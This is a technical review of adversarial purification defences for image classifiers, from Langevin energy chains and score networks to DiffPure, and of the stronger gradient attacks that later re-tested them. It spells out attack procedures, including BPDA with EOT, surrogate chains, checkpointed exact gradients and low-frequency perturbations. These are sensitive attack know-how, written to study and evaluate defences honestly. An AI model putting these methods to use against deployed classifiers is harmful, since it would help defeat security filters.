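The older energies gained so little from 1,500 steps because their long chains end in the oversaturated images that Nijkamp and colleagues had described. The JEM chain loses 17 points of clean accuracy as its images drift toward oversaturation. Du and Mordatch's limit of 0.03 prevents this drift, but Hill and colleagues point out that it also preserves part of the attack, however long the chain runs, because the image can't move far from its attacked starting point.

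Their own remedy was to change optimisers partway through training. At every update they took images from a stored bank, ran 100 Langevin steps on them to generate the images that training needs, and returned the results to the bank. For the first 50,000 updates they used Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight. Short chains soon produced realistic pictures, but long chains still produced very unrealistic ones. They then switched to plain stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate for another 100,000 updates. The short-run pictures hardly changed in this phase, while the long-run pictures slowly came to resemble them. The procedure took a fifth of the computing that Nijkamp and colleagues had needed for a stable energy.

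Hill and colleagues tested whether this stability mattered by training the same network with Adam throughout and using it as a purifier. Like other groups' short chains, its short chains did not defend against BPDA with EOT, and its long chains produced images that the classifier could not label even without an attack. With the stable energy, chains of up to 100 steps also gave almost no robustness. Robustness then rose gradually with chain length and levelled off at about 2,000 steps. They chose 1,500 steps as a compromise between robustness, clean accuracy and computation.

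The energy network had fewer than 700,000 weights and ran 20 to 30 times faster than the two older models. Purifying a batch of 100 images still took about 13 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

### One prediction from 150 chains

When a purifier draws fresh noise on each run, the classifier's label for the same image can change between runs. If the defense classifies only one purified copy, an attacker may succeed by luck, and she can try again after every step of the attack. If a borderline image has a 2% chance of a wrong label on each try, the chance of at least one wrong label in 50 tries is 64%, even if the perturbation has no effect.

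Hill and colleagues therefore define the defended classifier as an average over all possible noise,

$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(T(x))\big]\approx\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}f(\hat x_h),$$

where $\hat x_1,\dots,\hat x_H$ are the end points of $H$ separate chains from the same input, and $f$ returns the classifier's scores before they become probabilities. $F$ itself is not random, and more chains approximate it better. They found many images whose label varied from run to run with about ten chains but was consistently right with about 150.

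Averaging hides nothing from the attacker, since an EOT attack targets $F$ itself, but it makes the criterion for a successful attack stricter. Earlier evaluations accepted a wrong label from one chain, or from the 10 to 30 chains the attacker was already running. Some of those successes may have been luck, so the stricter criterion is fair to the defender.

### The attack and its result

Against each test image, Hill and colleagues ran the following attack.

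1. Start from a random point within 8/255 of the image.
2. Run 15 chains of 1,500 steps each and average the classifier's scores.
3. If the averaged label is wrong, run 150 chains. If the label is still wrong, the attack has succeeded.
4. Otherwise compute the gradient of the loss at each of the 15 purified images, average the gradients, and apply the result to the attacked image as if the purifier were the identity.
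5. Take a PGD step of 2/255 and repeat, for 50 steps in all.

The attack was repeated from five random starting points. A single attempt on an image that survives all 50 attack steps needs more than 1.1 million Langevin steps, and one pass over the 10,000 test images took about two and a half days on four GPUs.

On CIFAR-10, the purifier had a clean accuracy of 84.12% and a robust accuracy of 54.90%. Classifiers with standard adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 45.8%, and the best adversarially trained model in the comparison had 62.5%. An earlier Langevin purifier by Srinivasan and colleagues, built on a denoising autoencoder, had 0.48%. On CIFAR-100, the newer purifier's clean accuracy was 51.66% and its robust accuracy was 26.10%.

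This result was striking because the classifier itself had no protection. Hill and colleagues wrote that they had resolved the long-standing problem of securing such a classifier after training. In principle, a user could put one purifier in front of many models, whereas adversarial training has to be repeated for each model.

They also checked whether a larger attack would have succeeded more often. Most successes came within the first 50 steps, and a few more within several hundred. The attack stopped getting stronger at 20 to 30 chains per step, so 15 were slightly too few. On these grounds they call their figure an accurate approximation of the ideal classifier's accuracy against BPDA with EOT, a claim that doesn't extend to other attacks.

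### Why the chain resists BPDA

Part of the explanation Hill and colleagues give for their result is chaos. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points move apart exponentially. The usual measure is the maximal Lyapunov exponent,

$$\lambda=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\log\frac{|\delta(t)|}{|\delta(0)|},$$

where $\delta(t)$ is the gap at time $t$ between two chains that start very close together and receive the same noise. A positive exponent means that the gap grows. They measured it for different amounts of noise and found that the setting they use for purification lies just inside the chaotic range.

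In a chaotic chain, the gap between a clean and an attacked image grows, whereas in the single-bowl example it shrank at every step. The gap soon depends little on the original perturbation, and chains started from the two images can end at different pictures of the same ship.

Hill and colleagues present chaos as an effective defence against BPDA. When the attacker changes her perturbation slightly, the chain magnifies the change unpredictably, so the gradient at the next purified image gives her little help in choosing a direction. But by the standards of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, this is an obfuscated gradient, which doesn't show that harmful perturbations are scarce. The loss averaged over the noise may still vary smoothly with the input even when every chain is erratic.

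BPDA with the identity assumes that the purifier's output stays close to its input, and such a long chain also makes that assumption less reliable. The noise from 1,500 steps would on its own spread each colour value by about 99 levels, and only the energy gradient keeps the picture recognisable. A purified image of a ship may still look like the same ship, but a gradient computed at its pixels may not suit the original image.

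### A score network and ten steps

Yoon and colleagues wanted to avoid the long chain. They argued that a purifier uses only the slope of the energy, which an energy network learns only as a by-product. They instead trained a network $s$ to estimate the score directly, by adding Gaussian noise to real images and having the network predict the direction back to the originals. Removing noise is also closer to a purifier's job than assigning energies is. They trained on 232 noise levels, from barely visible to overwhelming.

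Purification begins with one large dose of noise, followed by noiseless steps:

$$x_0=x+\varepsilon,\qquad x_t=x_{t-1}+\alpha_{t-1}\,s(x_{t-1}).$$

The standard deviation of $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, or 64 levels. Such noise has a Euclidean length of about 13.9 on a CIFAR-10 image, while a perturbation of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74, so the noise masks the perturbation. The noise also makes the image resemble the network's training images.

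The purifier chooses the step size $\alpha$ as it goes. Suppose that near the current image the network's output is $-(x-\mu)/\sigma$, which points towards a nearby clean image $\mu$ but with an unknown scale $\sigma$. A step of $\alpha=\lambda\sigma$ then closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap. To estimate $\sigma$, the purifier takes a tiny trial step to $x'=x+\delta s(x)$ and checks how much the output changes, which gives

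$$\alpha=\lambda\delta\left(1-\frac{s(x)^{\top}s(x')}{\|s(x)\|^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

If the output hardly changes, the scale is large and the purifier can take a long step.

Yoon and colleagues used up to ten steps per run and averaged the class probabilities over ten runs. Each step needs two evaluations of the network, so a prediction takes at most 200 evaluations, compared with 225,000 for 150 chains of 1,500 steps. The difference in computation is smaller than the difference in evaluations, because the score network has more than 40 times as many weights as the energy network.

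They tested the purifier with more attacks than was usual. Besides BPDA, they used two joint attacks, which combine the classifier's gradient with either the score or the change that purification makes to the image. They also used SPSA, which doesn't need backpropagation and which Uesato and colleagues had used to break PixelDefend. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For the noisy version of the purifier, BPDA and the joint attacks used EOT over 15 noise draws.

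| Attack | With initial noise | Without initial noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.14% | 90.60% |
| BPDA | 70.01% | 76.87% |
| Joint, using the score | 70.61% | 80.81% |
| Joint, using the purified image | 78.39% | 80.58% |
| SPSA | 80.80% | 47.6% |

Without noise (right-hand column), SPSA reduced accuracy almost 30 points more than BPDA did, even though SPSA used no gradients from inside the system. An attack with less access doing better than one with full access is on the list of symptoms of obfuscated gradients. BPDA was therefore missing many perturbations that were harmful when the purifier ran without noise.

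The symptom disappears with noise, which Yoon and colleagues took as evidence that noise had fixed the weakness. The noise may instead have disabled SPSA, which compares the loss at two nearby points. When the purifier adds fresh noise of 64 levels to each point, most of the difference between the losses can come from the noise. The defended system kept 80.80% accuracy under SPSA, slightly more than the 80.24% it kept under PGD computed on the classifier alone, so SPSA gained nothing from access to the whole system.

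The choice of noise level also depended heavily on the attack. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the purifier kept more than 85% accuracy under PGD on the bare classifier but only 41% under BPDA with EOT. Tuning against the first attack would have led to a setting that failed against the second, adaptive one. Yoon and colleagues chose 0.25 using a rule of thumb based on the typical distance between images. Of the eight levels they tried, it also gave the highest accuracy under BPDA with EOT, but the ranking could be different under a stronger attack.

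Their list of attacks includes the formula for an attack that uses the full gradient of the purifier and classifier together, but their tables of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 include no result for it.

### Exact gradients through ten steps

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defences that run an iterative computation for each incoming image, including Yoon, Hwang and Lee's purifier. They noticed that BPDA was unnecessary for this purifier because it consists only of forward passes through a score network, which standard software can differentiate.

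They ran ten steps of Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and averaged the exact gradient over 200 noise draws at each step. Accuracy on 1,000 images was 33.7%, compared with 69.71% in Yoon and colleagues' strongest BPDA test.

This attack averaged over 200 draws instead of the original 15, so either the extra averaging or the exact gradient could have made the difference. The original team's results suggest it was the gradient, because raising the number of draws in their BPDA attack from 15 to 50 lowered accuracy only from 70.01% to 67.60%. Croce and colleagues also didn't run many more purifications. Their attack used 2,000 per image (10 steps with 200 draws each), and the longest BPDA attack used 1,500 (100 steps with 15 draws each).

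Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, reached almost the same figure with different settings. On 512 images, accuracy was 66.91% under BPDA and 33.48% under 200 steps of PGD with exact gradients and 20 noise draws. With a larger classifier, accuracy under the exact attack was 37.11%. Under AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks widely used on ordinary classifiers, accuracy was 59.53%, so replacing BPDA with AutoAttack would still have overestimated the purifier's accuracy by 26 points compared with the 33.48% result.

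*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), a paper about a newer purifier, still lists both figures for the method, 70.01% under BPDA with EOT and 37.27% under PGD with EOT.

The purifier raised the classifier's accuracy under these attacks from 0% to 33.7%, although a stronger attack might reduce it further. But Croce and colleagues measured a prediction time 176 times that of the classifier alone, and standard adversarial training gives more than 40% accuracy without adding computation per prediction. Had these results been known in 2021, the comparison would have shown the purifier doing worse than adversarial training instead of clearly better.

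### Why nobody differentiated through 1,500 steps

Ten steps are easy to differentiate, and a Langevin chain is differentiable in the same way. The noise doesn't depend on the input, so it drops out, and the gradient that the attacker wants is a product with one factor per step:

$$\nabla_{x_0}L=J_0^{\top}J_1^{\top}\cdots J_{K-1}^{\top}\,\nabla_{x_K}L,\qquad J_k=I-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2U(x_k).$$

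Here $\nabla^2U$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy. The attacker doesn't need to form the full matrix, because backpropagation can compute its product with a vector. But each factor depends on the image at that step, and by default the software keeps the network's internal values from every step in memory until the backward pass.

That takes a lot of memory. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps of a CIFAR-10 diffusion model into 40 gigabytes. At that rate, 1,500 steps would need 3,000 gigabytes. The energy network in *Stochastic Security* was much smaller, which would reduce the total, but each of its steps also requires second derivatives. According to Lee and Kim, this memory problem is why most designers of such purifiers treated BPDA as the strongest adaptive attack available.

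An attacker can save memory by storing only the images and recomputing the rest, but this takes more time. Time was also limited in 2020, since the BPDA test already took days even without a backward pass through the chain.

There was also little reason to expect end-to-end attacks to work better. Hill and colleagues had found that, against the two older models, they did no better than attacks that ignored the purifier. A chaotic chain magnifies small differences, which seemed likely to make end-to-end attacks even less effective. Croce and colleagues likewise acknowledge that BPDA can become weaker when a purifier runs for many iterations, and that exact gradients can vanish or explode.

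They do suggest a compromise, which they used against a different purifier, by Shi and colleagues. They averaged the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images instead of using only the last one. Accuracy under this attack was 3.7%, compared with the 51.02% the designers had reported under a one-step attack on the classifier alone. This variant of BPDA doesn't need a backward pass through the purifier, so memory limits would not have prevented its use on a long Langevin chain. The test in *Stochastic Security* used only the final images.

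The 54.9% therefore means only that, for that share of the test images, five attempts of 50 steps, guided by the classifier's gradient at the purified image, found no perturbation that fooled the average of 150 chains. The checks with more steps and more chains make it unlikely that a longer attack of the same kind would have succeeded on many more images, but they can't show whether that gradient pointed the attack in the right direction. The ten-step purifier had passed a similar check, losing only 0.3 points when Yoon and colleagues raised the number of BPDA steps from 40 to 100, but it later lost 36 points to an attack using exact gradients.

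The long chain might have done better than the ten-step method under re-testing, since it uses a different network and different dynamics. But Croce and colleagues did not include it among the nine defences they re-tested, and a year later Lee and Kim had only its original score under BPDA and EOT to report.

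## From 2022: diffusion purifiers and the difficulty of computing their gradients

Diffusion purifiers, which take around 100 steps, raised the same memory problem as the 1,500-step Langevin chain, but researchers began working on it as soon as the first ones appeared. The measured robust accuracy of DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, fell from 70.6% on CIFAR-10 in 2022 to about 47% a year later because attackers could compute better gradients through the same purifier.

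### DiffPure

DiffPure, the diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues, adds noise to an image up to a chosen time $t^*$ and then removes it. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they used $t^*=0.1$ and removed the noise in 100 steps of 0.001. With the usual noise schedule, the noise at $t^*$ has a standard deviation of about 41 grey levels, five times the attacker's budget, and the image has lost about 5% of its contrast.

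Their proof that noise makes clean and attacked images more alike favours a large $t^*$. A second theorem favours a small one. With high probability, the purified image $\hat x(0)$ differs from the clean image $x$ by at most

$$\|\hat x(0)-x\|\le\|\delta\|+C\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}+C_s\gamma,\qquad \gamma=\tfrac12\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds .$$

Here $\beta(s)$ is the rate at which the schedule adds noise, $C$ grows with the number of colour values, and $C_s$ bounds the size of the score. The last two terms grow with $t^*$. The bound is lowest at $t^*=0$, where there is no purification, so it only measures the damage that purification might do. Together the theorems suggest that an intermediate $t^*$ is best, but they don't give its value or show that a classifier will label the result correctly.

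*ADBM* (2024) shows the trade-off in a re-test of DiffPure. With 100 noising steps, clean accuracy was 92.38% and robust accuracy was 42.16%. With 150 steps, clean accuracy fell to 87.89% and robust accuracy rose to 49.02%.

Nie and colleagues based their main result for DiffPure on AutoAttack, with gradients computed through the purifier. Accuracy under this attack was 70.64% on 512 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same type trained without extra data. Clean accuracy was 89.02%. Under BPDA with EOT, the usual test for purifiers, DiffPure's accuracy was 81.40%, 11 points higher than that of the ten-step score purifier. Its main drawback was speed, as classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 10.56 seconds instead of 0.055.

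They also compared their method with Langevin sampling, using the same diffusion network for both. The Langevin version used only the score at time 0, the one for clean images, and they tuned its settings for the best result. A third version followed the diffusion schedule but added no noise in the reverse process.

| Sampling method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin, score at time 0 | 87.36% | 38.54% |
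| Diffusion schedule, no noise on the way back | 90.79% | 39.86% |
| Diffusion schedule with noise (DiffPure) | 89.02% | 70.64% |

They explain the first row by arguing that a score learnt on clean images is unreliable on perturbed ones, whereas DiffPure uses a score suited to each noise level. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't cover the energy network in *Stochastic Security*, which Hill and colleagues trained specifically for long chains. The comparison also depends on the attack being equally effective against all three versions.

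### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues avoided storing the network's internal values from every step by using the adjoint method, which treats purification as a differential equation that can run in either direction. If the image follows $dx/ds=F(x,s)$ plus noise, where $s$ is time along the purification, the gradient $g=\partial L/\partial x$ follows

$$\frac{dg}{ds}=-\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} g .$$

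The attacker starts from the purified image and the classifier's gradient at that image, and solves both equations backwards with the same noise. She recomputes each intermediate image as needed instead of storing it, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

The result is exact only for infinitely small steps. For example, if a process increases a value by 10% at each step, it turns 1 into 1.1, but the step back subtracts 10% of 1.1 and gives 0.99. After 100 steps forward and 100 back, 1 has become 0.37. A diffusion purifier's steps change values much less than this, but the recreated images are still slightly wrong. The attacker therefore evaluates the network's derivatives at the wrong images and multiplies 100 of them together.

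Nie and colleagues made three checks. First, they compared the method with a known formula for a one-dimensional Gaussian, and the error shrank with the step size. But the score of a Gaussian has the same slope everywhere, so evaluating it at the wrong image does no harm and the check could not have revealed this problem. Second, they made the steps ten times smaller, which hardly changed robust accuracy. Third, they averaged over more noise draws, and robust accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack stopped falling after five draws. Averaging removes random errors from a gradient but leaves systematic ones, so this check could not show that the gradient was right.

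### Surrogate chains

A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in many short steps or a few long ones, and Lee and Kim used this to design an attack. Their attacker builds a shorter copy of the purifier, with 20 steps of 0.005 instead of 100 steps of 0.001, and backpropagates through the copy. This resembles BPDA, but the copy is a much better stand-in than the identity because both its outputs and its gradients are similar to the purifier's.

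They attacked DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with 20 noise draws per gradient. PGD ran for 200 steps and BPDA for 100.

| Gradient used in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% |
| Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| Surrogate, 4 steps | 62.93% |
| Surrogate, 10 steps | 50.12% |
| Surrogate, 20 steps | 46.84% |

Accuracy was still falling at 20 steps, the most that fit in memory. The surrogate gradient also differs from the true one, so this experiment doesn't directly measure the adjoint method's error. Lee and Kim measured it directly in a smaller experiment, running the noiseless version of the purifier in ten steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Under the same attack, this purifier's accuracy was 70.47% with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with exact ones. A four-step surrogate gave 36.41%, almost as low as the exact gradient.

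Testing with AutoAttack had also made DiffPure look more robust than it was. With surrogate gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points higher than under PGD. Lee and Kim therefore recommended PGD with EOT, using exact gradients wherever memory allowed and surrogates otherwise. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) cites their comparison to justify testing a new defence with surrogate gradients throughout, although exact gradients were feasible by then.

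Better gradients also changed which designs looked good. GDMP, a guided diffusion purifier, pulls each intermediate image towards the uploaded one to preserve its content. Lee and Kim tested it without guidance, with guidance based on mean squared error, and with guidance based on the structural similarity index (SSIM).

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | Surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
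| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guiding purification towards the uploaded image also guides it towards the perturbation, and SSIM was by far the least robust of the three under the stronger attack. A designer who relied on BPDA would have chosen SSIM, since under that attack it was about as robust as the others and it had by far the best clean accuracy.

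Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers more robust, but Lee and Kim found the opposite. One such classifier had 69.03% accuracy under attack on its own and 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier. Lee and Kim's own purifier, which repeats purification eight times with increasing noise, reached 55.82% with an ordinary classifier. This was the lowest of six results, each from a different surrogate. The highest was 62.73%, so the figure depends a good deal on how many surrogates the evaluator tries.

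### Gradient checkpointing

An attacker can compute the exact gradient through any number of steps, for example DiffPure with 100 steps, by storing only the images between steps and recomputing the rest.

1. Run the purifier forwards, saving the image and the noise draw at every step but none of the network's internal values.
2. Compute the classifier's loss at the purified image, and its gradient there.
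3. Take the saved image from just before the last step and run that one step again with the same noise, this time keeping the internal values.
4. Backpropagate the gradient through that step, then delete the internal values.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the step before, and so on back to the first noisy image.
6. Multiply by $\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}$, the factor by which the initial mixing scaled the uploaded image.

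Checkpointing uses the ordinary chain rule and gives the same gradient as full storage. It stores the actual intermediate images, whereas the adjoint method reconstructs them by running the equation backwards. A CIFAR-10 image takes up 12 kilobytes, so even 1,500 of them fit into less than 20 megabytes. Checkpointing requires one extra forward pass per step. Since a backward pass takes roughly as long as two forward passes, computing the gradient takes about a third longer.

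The method had long been in use for training large networks. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, applied it to diffusion purifiers and showed that memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps. They also worried that gradients might vanish or explode on the way through thousands of network layers, so they added a second loss,

$$L=L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[w(t)\,d(x_t,x'_t)\big],$$

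where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss, $x_t$ is the image at noise level $t$ on the way in, $x'_t$ is the image at the same level on the way back, and $d$ is the distance between them. The attacker tries to make the two paths diverge. Because this loss applies at intermediate steps, part of its gradient has a shorter way to travel.

DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%, and from 40.93% to 28.13% on ImageNet at 4/255. It also lowered the robust accuracy of a purifier based on a discrete diffusion model, which the adjoint method cannot handle, to 54.69%, compared with 75.00% under BPDA.

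Kang and colleagues compared DiffAttack with the adjoint attack, which used a different gradient and a different loss. The new gradient probably accounts for most of the difference in their results. Lee and Kim had already reached 46.84% with the ordinary loss and a surrogate gradient, and in 2026 Du and colleagues got a lower figure than DiffAttack's using exact gradients and no extra loss.

### Errors in the exact gradients

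Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found mistakes in every earlier implementation of checkpointing for diffusion purifiers that they examined. One was a rounding error caused by a widely used library, which converts the time interval into a different number format. As a result, the recomputed step could call the diffusion network at a slightly different time from the original step. Other implementations left out the guidance in purifiers such as GDMP, where the uploaded image affects the result by a second route at every step. That guidance is itself a gradient, so attacking it requires second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default.

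MimicDiffusion was the most extreme case. It generates the purified image from pure noise and uses the uploaded image only as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance has no useful gradient. MimicDiffusion reported 92.67% robust accuracy. When the attack included the missing gradients, a majority vote over 128 purified copies classified only 25.78% of images correctly.

Kassis and colleagues also changed what counts as a successful attack. Most earlier tests purified the final attacked image once. With corrected gradients and only ten attack steps, this test gave 48.05% for DiffPure, no lower than Lee and Kim or DiffAttack had found. The much lower figures in *DiffBreak* come from two tests that purify each image several times. In the worst-case test, the attack succeeds if any of ten purified copies gets a wrong label at any attack step. In the majority test, it succeeds only if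 the most common label among the ten copies is wrong. The table gives results for 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

| Attack on DiffPure | Worst case | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffAttack, corrected gradients | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| Exact gradients, ordinary loss | 17.19% | 39.45% |

Under the worst-case measure, the attacker gets up to 1,000 tries per image, with ten copies at each of up to 100 attack steps. An image with a one in 500 chance of getting a wrong label on each try would fail this test 86% of the time, even if the perturbation had no effect. That is why even BPDA brings the worst-case figure down to 32.81%. Kassis and colleagues defend the measure because many real attackers, such as spammers, can resubmit. It is the relevant measure for those attackers, but it is weak evidence of whether the perturbation itself works.

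The majority vote filters out most of this luck, and under it the quality of the gradient makes a difference of 33 points. The majority-vote results also confirm that DiffAttack's extra loss did not strengthen the attack on DiffPure. Against GDMP, exact gradients with the ordinary loss reduced the majority-vote figure to 16.80%, compared with 53.52% under BPDA.

Kassis and colleagues also present a theorem that an attack through the purifier "implicitly" changes the diffusion network's parameters and so makes it generate adversarial images. The weights don't literally change, and the proof mainly shows that the attack's gradient passes through every step of the purifier, which doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed. The underlying point is still good, because the argument that purified images must be natural assumes that the network estimates the score correctly, and an attacker can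 look for images on which it does not.

### Does the randomness protect?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, argue that diffusion purifiers owe most of their robustness to randomness and remove perturbations rather poorly. They tested this by giving the attacker the exact noise the purifier would draw. They used two purifiers, one that added noise at the start and during denoising, and one that added it only at the start.

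When the attacker knew the values of the initial noise, the second purifier lost almost all its robustness, while the first kept a significant part until the attacker also knew the noise added during the reverse process. Once the attacker knew all the noise, both were easy to fool. This suggests that the initial noise does not protect by drowning out the perturbation. If it did, revealing its values should have done similar damage to both purifiers.

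*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) had come to the opposite conclusion, attributing most of DiffPure's robustness to the denoising. In its experiments, DiffPure kept 67% accuracy under attack with one fixed noise pattern and 88% with random noise. Alternating between three fixed patterns also gave 88%. But 88% is close to DiffPure's clean accuracy, so the attack had barely worked on the random version, and the comparison is weak evidence about where the robustness comes from.

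The protection is still real despite Liu and colleagues' result. The usual rules let the defender keep fresh noise secret, and a perturbation tuned to one draw may fail on the next. The strength of the protection depends on how many images have a perturbation that works for most draws, and EOT is designed to find such perturbations.

Averaging gradients over more noise draws helps the attacker. Liu and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on DiffPure and three similar purifiers, first with one noise draw per gradient and then with ten. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 69.04% to 55.96%, and the other three lost 12 to 13 points. Using ten draws takes ten times as much computation, which is a serious obstacle for researchers. Lee and Kim estimated that one experiment with 30 network evaluations per purification, 20 draws and 200 attack steps would occupy a high-end graphics card for almost ten days.

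Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, suspected that averaging was the problem, because gradients from noise draws that resist the attack dilute those from draws that don't. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable draws. When Kassis and colleagues re-ran it with corrected gradients, DiffPure's majority vote got only three fewer images right, out of 256, than it did under plain averaging. Against GDMP, the attack did clearly worse than plain averaging.

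So the attack needs more compute with EOT, but it still works. Under majority vote, DiffPure's accuracy was 91.02% on clean images and 39.45% on attacked ones. For about half of the test images, the attack found a perturbation within 8/255 that misled the classifier on most draws. The remaining 39% may partly reflect real robustness and partly the limits of an attack that used ten draws per gradient.

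Kassis and colleagues brought this remainder close to zero, but only under a different limit on the perturbation. They reasoned that noise easily drowns out changes to individual pixels, while smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels should survive better. Their low-frequency attack passes the image through a series of small blurring filters, with separately optimised weights at each pixel. It limits LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to a person, instead of the change to each colour value. DiffPure kept about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 128 copies voting, and 0% on ImageNet with eight. Wesego and Rooshenas likewise measured 0.0% for another version of DiffPure, though they found their own newer purifier substantially more robust. These perturbations can exceed 8/255, so the results don't replace the earlier figures.

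### Adding more noise

If randomness provides the protection, a designer might add more of it, as *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) does in both the forward and reverse diffusion processes. This much noise would normally turn some images into pictures of something else, so a correction during the reverse process aims to keep the result within a maximum distance of the uploaded image. The correction also aims for a minimum distance, because an attacked image lies close to the boundary between two classes and the classifier gets many of the images immediately around it wrong.

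NADD reached 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, about two points above the previous best. It takes 29 steps and 1.08 seconds per image, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's eightfold purifier on the same hardware. The short chain also makes exact gradients practical to compute, so Nguyen and colleagues did not have to approximate them.

Still, the main accuracy figure comes from AutoAttack, which had overestimated DiffPure's accuracy by 17 points compared with PGD and EOT. Nguyen and colleagues say their method does not rely on obfuscated gradients, but they also conjecture that the extra noise helps by disrupting attacks that use the diffusion model's estimates. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner would have classed that as a stochastic gradient, which an attacker can counter by averaging over more random draws. Because the purifier runs more than 40 times faster,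 the attacker can also average over more than 40 times as many draws in the same time.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack

Denoised smoothing gives a provable lower bound on robustness, which avoids the argument over gradients. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) showed that an off-the-shelf diffusion model works well as the denoiser. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the procedure for one copy of the image. The defender adds Gaussian noise with a chosen standard deviation $\sigma$, removes it with the diffusion model and classifies the result. To obtain a guarantee, the defender repeats this with many noise draws and takes the most common label.

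Suppose the system returns the label "ship" with probability $p$ over the noise. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the image merely shifts the centre of the Gaussian cloud of noisy images. However the denoiser and classifier behave, that shift cannot reduce the probability of "ship" below

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. This stays above one half, so "ship" keeps the majority, as long as

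$$\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The argument does not depend on gradients or on how the attacker chose $\delta$. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, no perturbation of $\ell_2$ length below 0.58 can change the majority label.

The defender can only estimate $p$ by sampling, so the guarantee is probabilistic, as *DiffSmooth* (2023) points out. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies are classified as "ship", she can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ exceeds 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.80. On a CIFAR-10 image, that covers every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation up to about 3.7/255, less than half the usual budget of 8/255. Covering the full budget with the same $\sigma$ would take about four trillion copies. A larger $\sigma$ extends the radius for a given $p$, but it also hides more of the image, so $p$ falls.

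*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* reports better certified results than any earlier defence for $\ell_2$ perturbations up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and up to 2 on ImageNet. A perturbation of length 2, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, changes each colour value by only 1.3 levels. Kassis and colleagues left certified defences out of their tests because of the small radii and the thousands of samples needed per image. The certificate also doesn't cover perturbations larger than its radius. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran the low-frequency attack on a purifier that removes the noise in a single step, its accuracy was 0.0%.

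## 2026: exact gradients through a Langevin chain

In May 2026, Du and colleagues published the first exact-gradient attack on a 1,500-step Langevin purifier. On their test images, the purifier's robust accuracy was 6.1% under exact gradients and 49.8% under BPDA with EOT, not far below the 54.9% reported in 2020. However, Du and colleagues had retrained the energy network with a smoother activation function, because the exact and BPDA gradients are the same for the original network. This leaves some doubt about whether the original defence is equally weak.

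### What BPDA leaves out

The exact gradient through a Langevin chain is the classifier's gradient at the purified image, multiplied by one matrix $I-\frac{\eta^2}{2}H(x_k)$ for each step, where $H$ is the Hessian of the energy, the matrix of its second derivatives. The same matrix describes how a step changes a small gap between two chains that receive the same noise. If the energy curves upwards in some direction, like the floor of a valley, the two chains move towards the same low point and the gap shrinks. If it curves downwards, like a ridge, they move apart.

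BPDA with the identity replaces the product of matrices with $I$. This is usually a good approximation for a single step, because the factor in front of the Hessian is only 0.00005 when $\eta=0.01$, but the errors compound over a long chain.

Take an image with only two pixels. Suppose each step multiplies the gap by 0.9 in the direction $(1,1)$, where both pixels rise together, and by 1.1 in the direction $(1,-1)$, where one rises as the other falls. After 50 steps these factors have become $0.9^{50}\approx0.005$ and $1.1^{50}\approx117$. If the classifier's gradient is $(1,\,0.5)$, the attacker can split it into the two directions and multiply each part by its factor:

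$$(1,\,0.5)=0.75\,(1,1)+0.25\,(1,-1)\;\longrightarrow\;0.75\times0.005\,(1,1)+0.25\times117\,(1,-1)\approx(29,\,-29).$$

Both entries of the classifier's gradient are positive, so BPDA raises both pixels. The exact gradient's second entry is negative, so the second pixel should be lowered instead. If BPDA raises both pixels by 8 levels, the purifier shrinks the change to 0.04 levels and the loss barely changes. If an attacker using the exact gradient raises the first pixel by a tenth of a level and lowers the second by the same amount, each purified pixel changes by about 12 levels, and the loss rises about 95 times as much as it does with BPDA.

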